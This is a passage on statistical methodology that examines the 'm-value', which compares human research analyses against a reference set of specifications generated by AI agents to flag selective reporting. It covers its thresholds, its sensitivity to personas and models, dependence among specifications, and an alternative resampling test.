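Suppose that 66 of the 4,392 specifications have a Z statistic at least as negative as the one in a report. The lower tail then contains 66/4,392 = 1.5% of the set, and

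m = 2 × 0.015 = 0.03.

One of the human analyses, with a Z statistic of −12.2, had this m-value. Miao and colleagues say that only about 3% of the agents' analyses matched or exceeded its result. Because the m-value doubles the share in one tail, about 1.5% were at least as extreme in the same direction.

The middle 95% of the agents' Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and a report has an m-value below 0.05 when its Z statistic falls outside that range. Of the 897 human analyses in the comparison, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws, and 1.8% had an m-value below 0.01. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human ones and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting.

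### How far to trust an m-value

The m-value has a serious weakness in that it doesn't fall below 0.05 for Z statistics between −5.3 and 2.9. Two analysts could report significant results in opposite directions, with Z statistics of −4 and 2.5, and neither would be flagged. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, the persona-driven agents' headline results averaged about −2.3 and 1.9. Both averages fall well inside the range, so the m-value would miss much of the bias that led Miao and colleagues to propose it. A large m-value therefore doesn't show that the analyst chose fairly or that the finding is robust, though a small one can flag an extreme result.

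The reference set is so wide partly because two-thirds of the runs came from agents with an assigned belief, which increasingly explored specifications that favoured it. Including these runs can make a suspicious result look ordinary. Suppose that 1% of the neutral agents' specifications, 1% of the pro-immigration agents' and 7% of the anti-immigration agents' are at least as negative as a very negative reported result. If each group contributes equally, the combined share is 3% and m is 0.06. Against the neutral agents alone, m is 0.02.

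Miao and colleagues include opposing personas because a neutral agent might never try some defensible analyses. This is a good reason to make the reference set broad, but it doesn't show how much weight each persona should have. They acknowledge that the m-value depends on the prompts, personas and software, and recommend reporting all of them. Otherwise, someone who wants a particular m-value could search for a reference set that produces it.

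The choice of language model can also affect which human analyses are flagged. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex and GPT-5.4, the ranking of the human results hardly changed (rank correlation 0.93), and 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. But most analyses were far from the threshold anyway, so the second figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. About 63 analyses (7%) changed sides, which is a lot compared with the roughly 121 that the original set flagged. A newer model that ignores personas might also produce a narrower set, which would make the same human result look more extreme.

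Agents may also miss analyses that people would try. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never used. Gao and Xiao found the same limitation in finance, where their agents disagreed about as much as human teams but tried a narrower set of choices. Miao and colleagues' instructions listed seven kinds of choice to vary, and *ForkSCOPE* warns that a fixed list can leave out small decisions that change a conclusion. A sound analysis can therefore get a small m-value if the agents overlooked that kind of analysis.

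Specifications from the same run are not independent, because an agent builds on its earlier work. If they were independent, the m-value of 0.03 would have a standard error of about 0.004. But the 4,392 specifications come from only 60 runs, about 73 per run. Even a within-run correlation of 0.1 in extreme-tail membership would multiply the variance by about 1 + 72 × 0.1 = 8.2. The standard error would then be about 0.01, and the 95% confidence interval for m would be about 0.01 to 0.05. Miao and colleagues account for this dependence in the reference set by resampling whole runs when they calculate uncertainty.

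The human results have the same problem. The 897 analyses come from 42 teams, about 21 per team, so six teams could account for all of the roughly 121 analyses with an m-value below 0.05. When Miao and colleagues test whether the human m-values are evenly spread, they treat the analyses as independent, so the tiny p-values overstate the evidence for selective reporting.

The human specifications also did not go through the AI review, which removed more than a quarter of the agents' specifications. Some human analyses may be extreme because their standard errors are too small. A Z statistic of −12.2 is suspicious in these data, since ignoring the clustering by country and year could easily inflate its magnitude. Such a mistake would not be evidence that a team had searched for the result.

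A rare analysis may be the best one. In Allen and Peterson's simulated hospital data, prices rose gradually after a merger, and few models allowed for this. An analysis that did could report a larger and more accurate effect than most others. It might then get a small m-value against a reference set of ordinary analyses because it was right, while a common mistake would look typical. Reviewers should treat a small m-value as a reason to examine the choices behind a result, not to reject it.

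Gunsilius and colleagues add that an m-value does not test a result against its own null hypothesis, so a result can be typical of the reference set without being strong evidence of an effect. Their alternative is to resample the data to simulate no effect, accounting for whether the agent would still have selected the same analysis. This measures how often the whole procedure, including the search, would produce so strong a result by chance. It needs no reference set of other analyses, but repeating it requires the original prompt and access to the same model.
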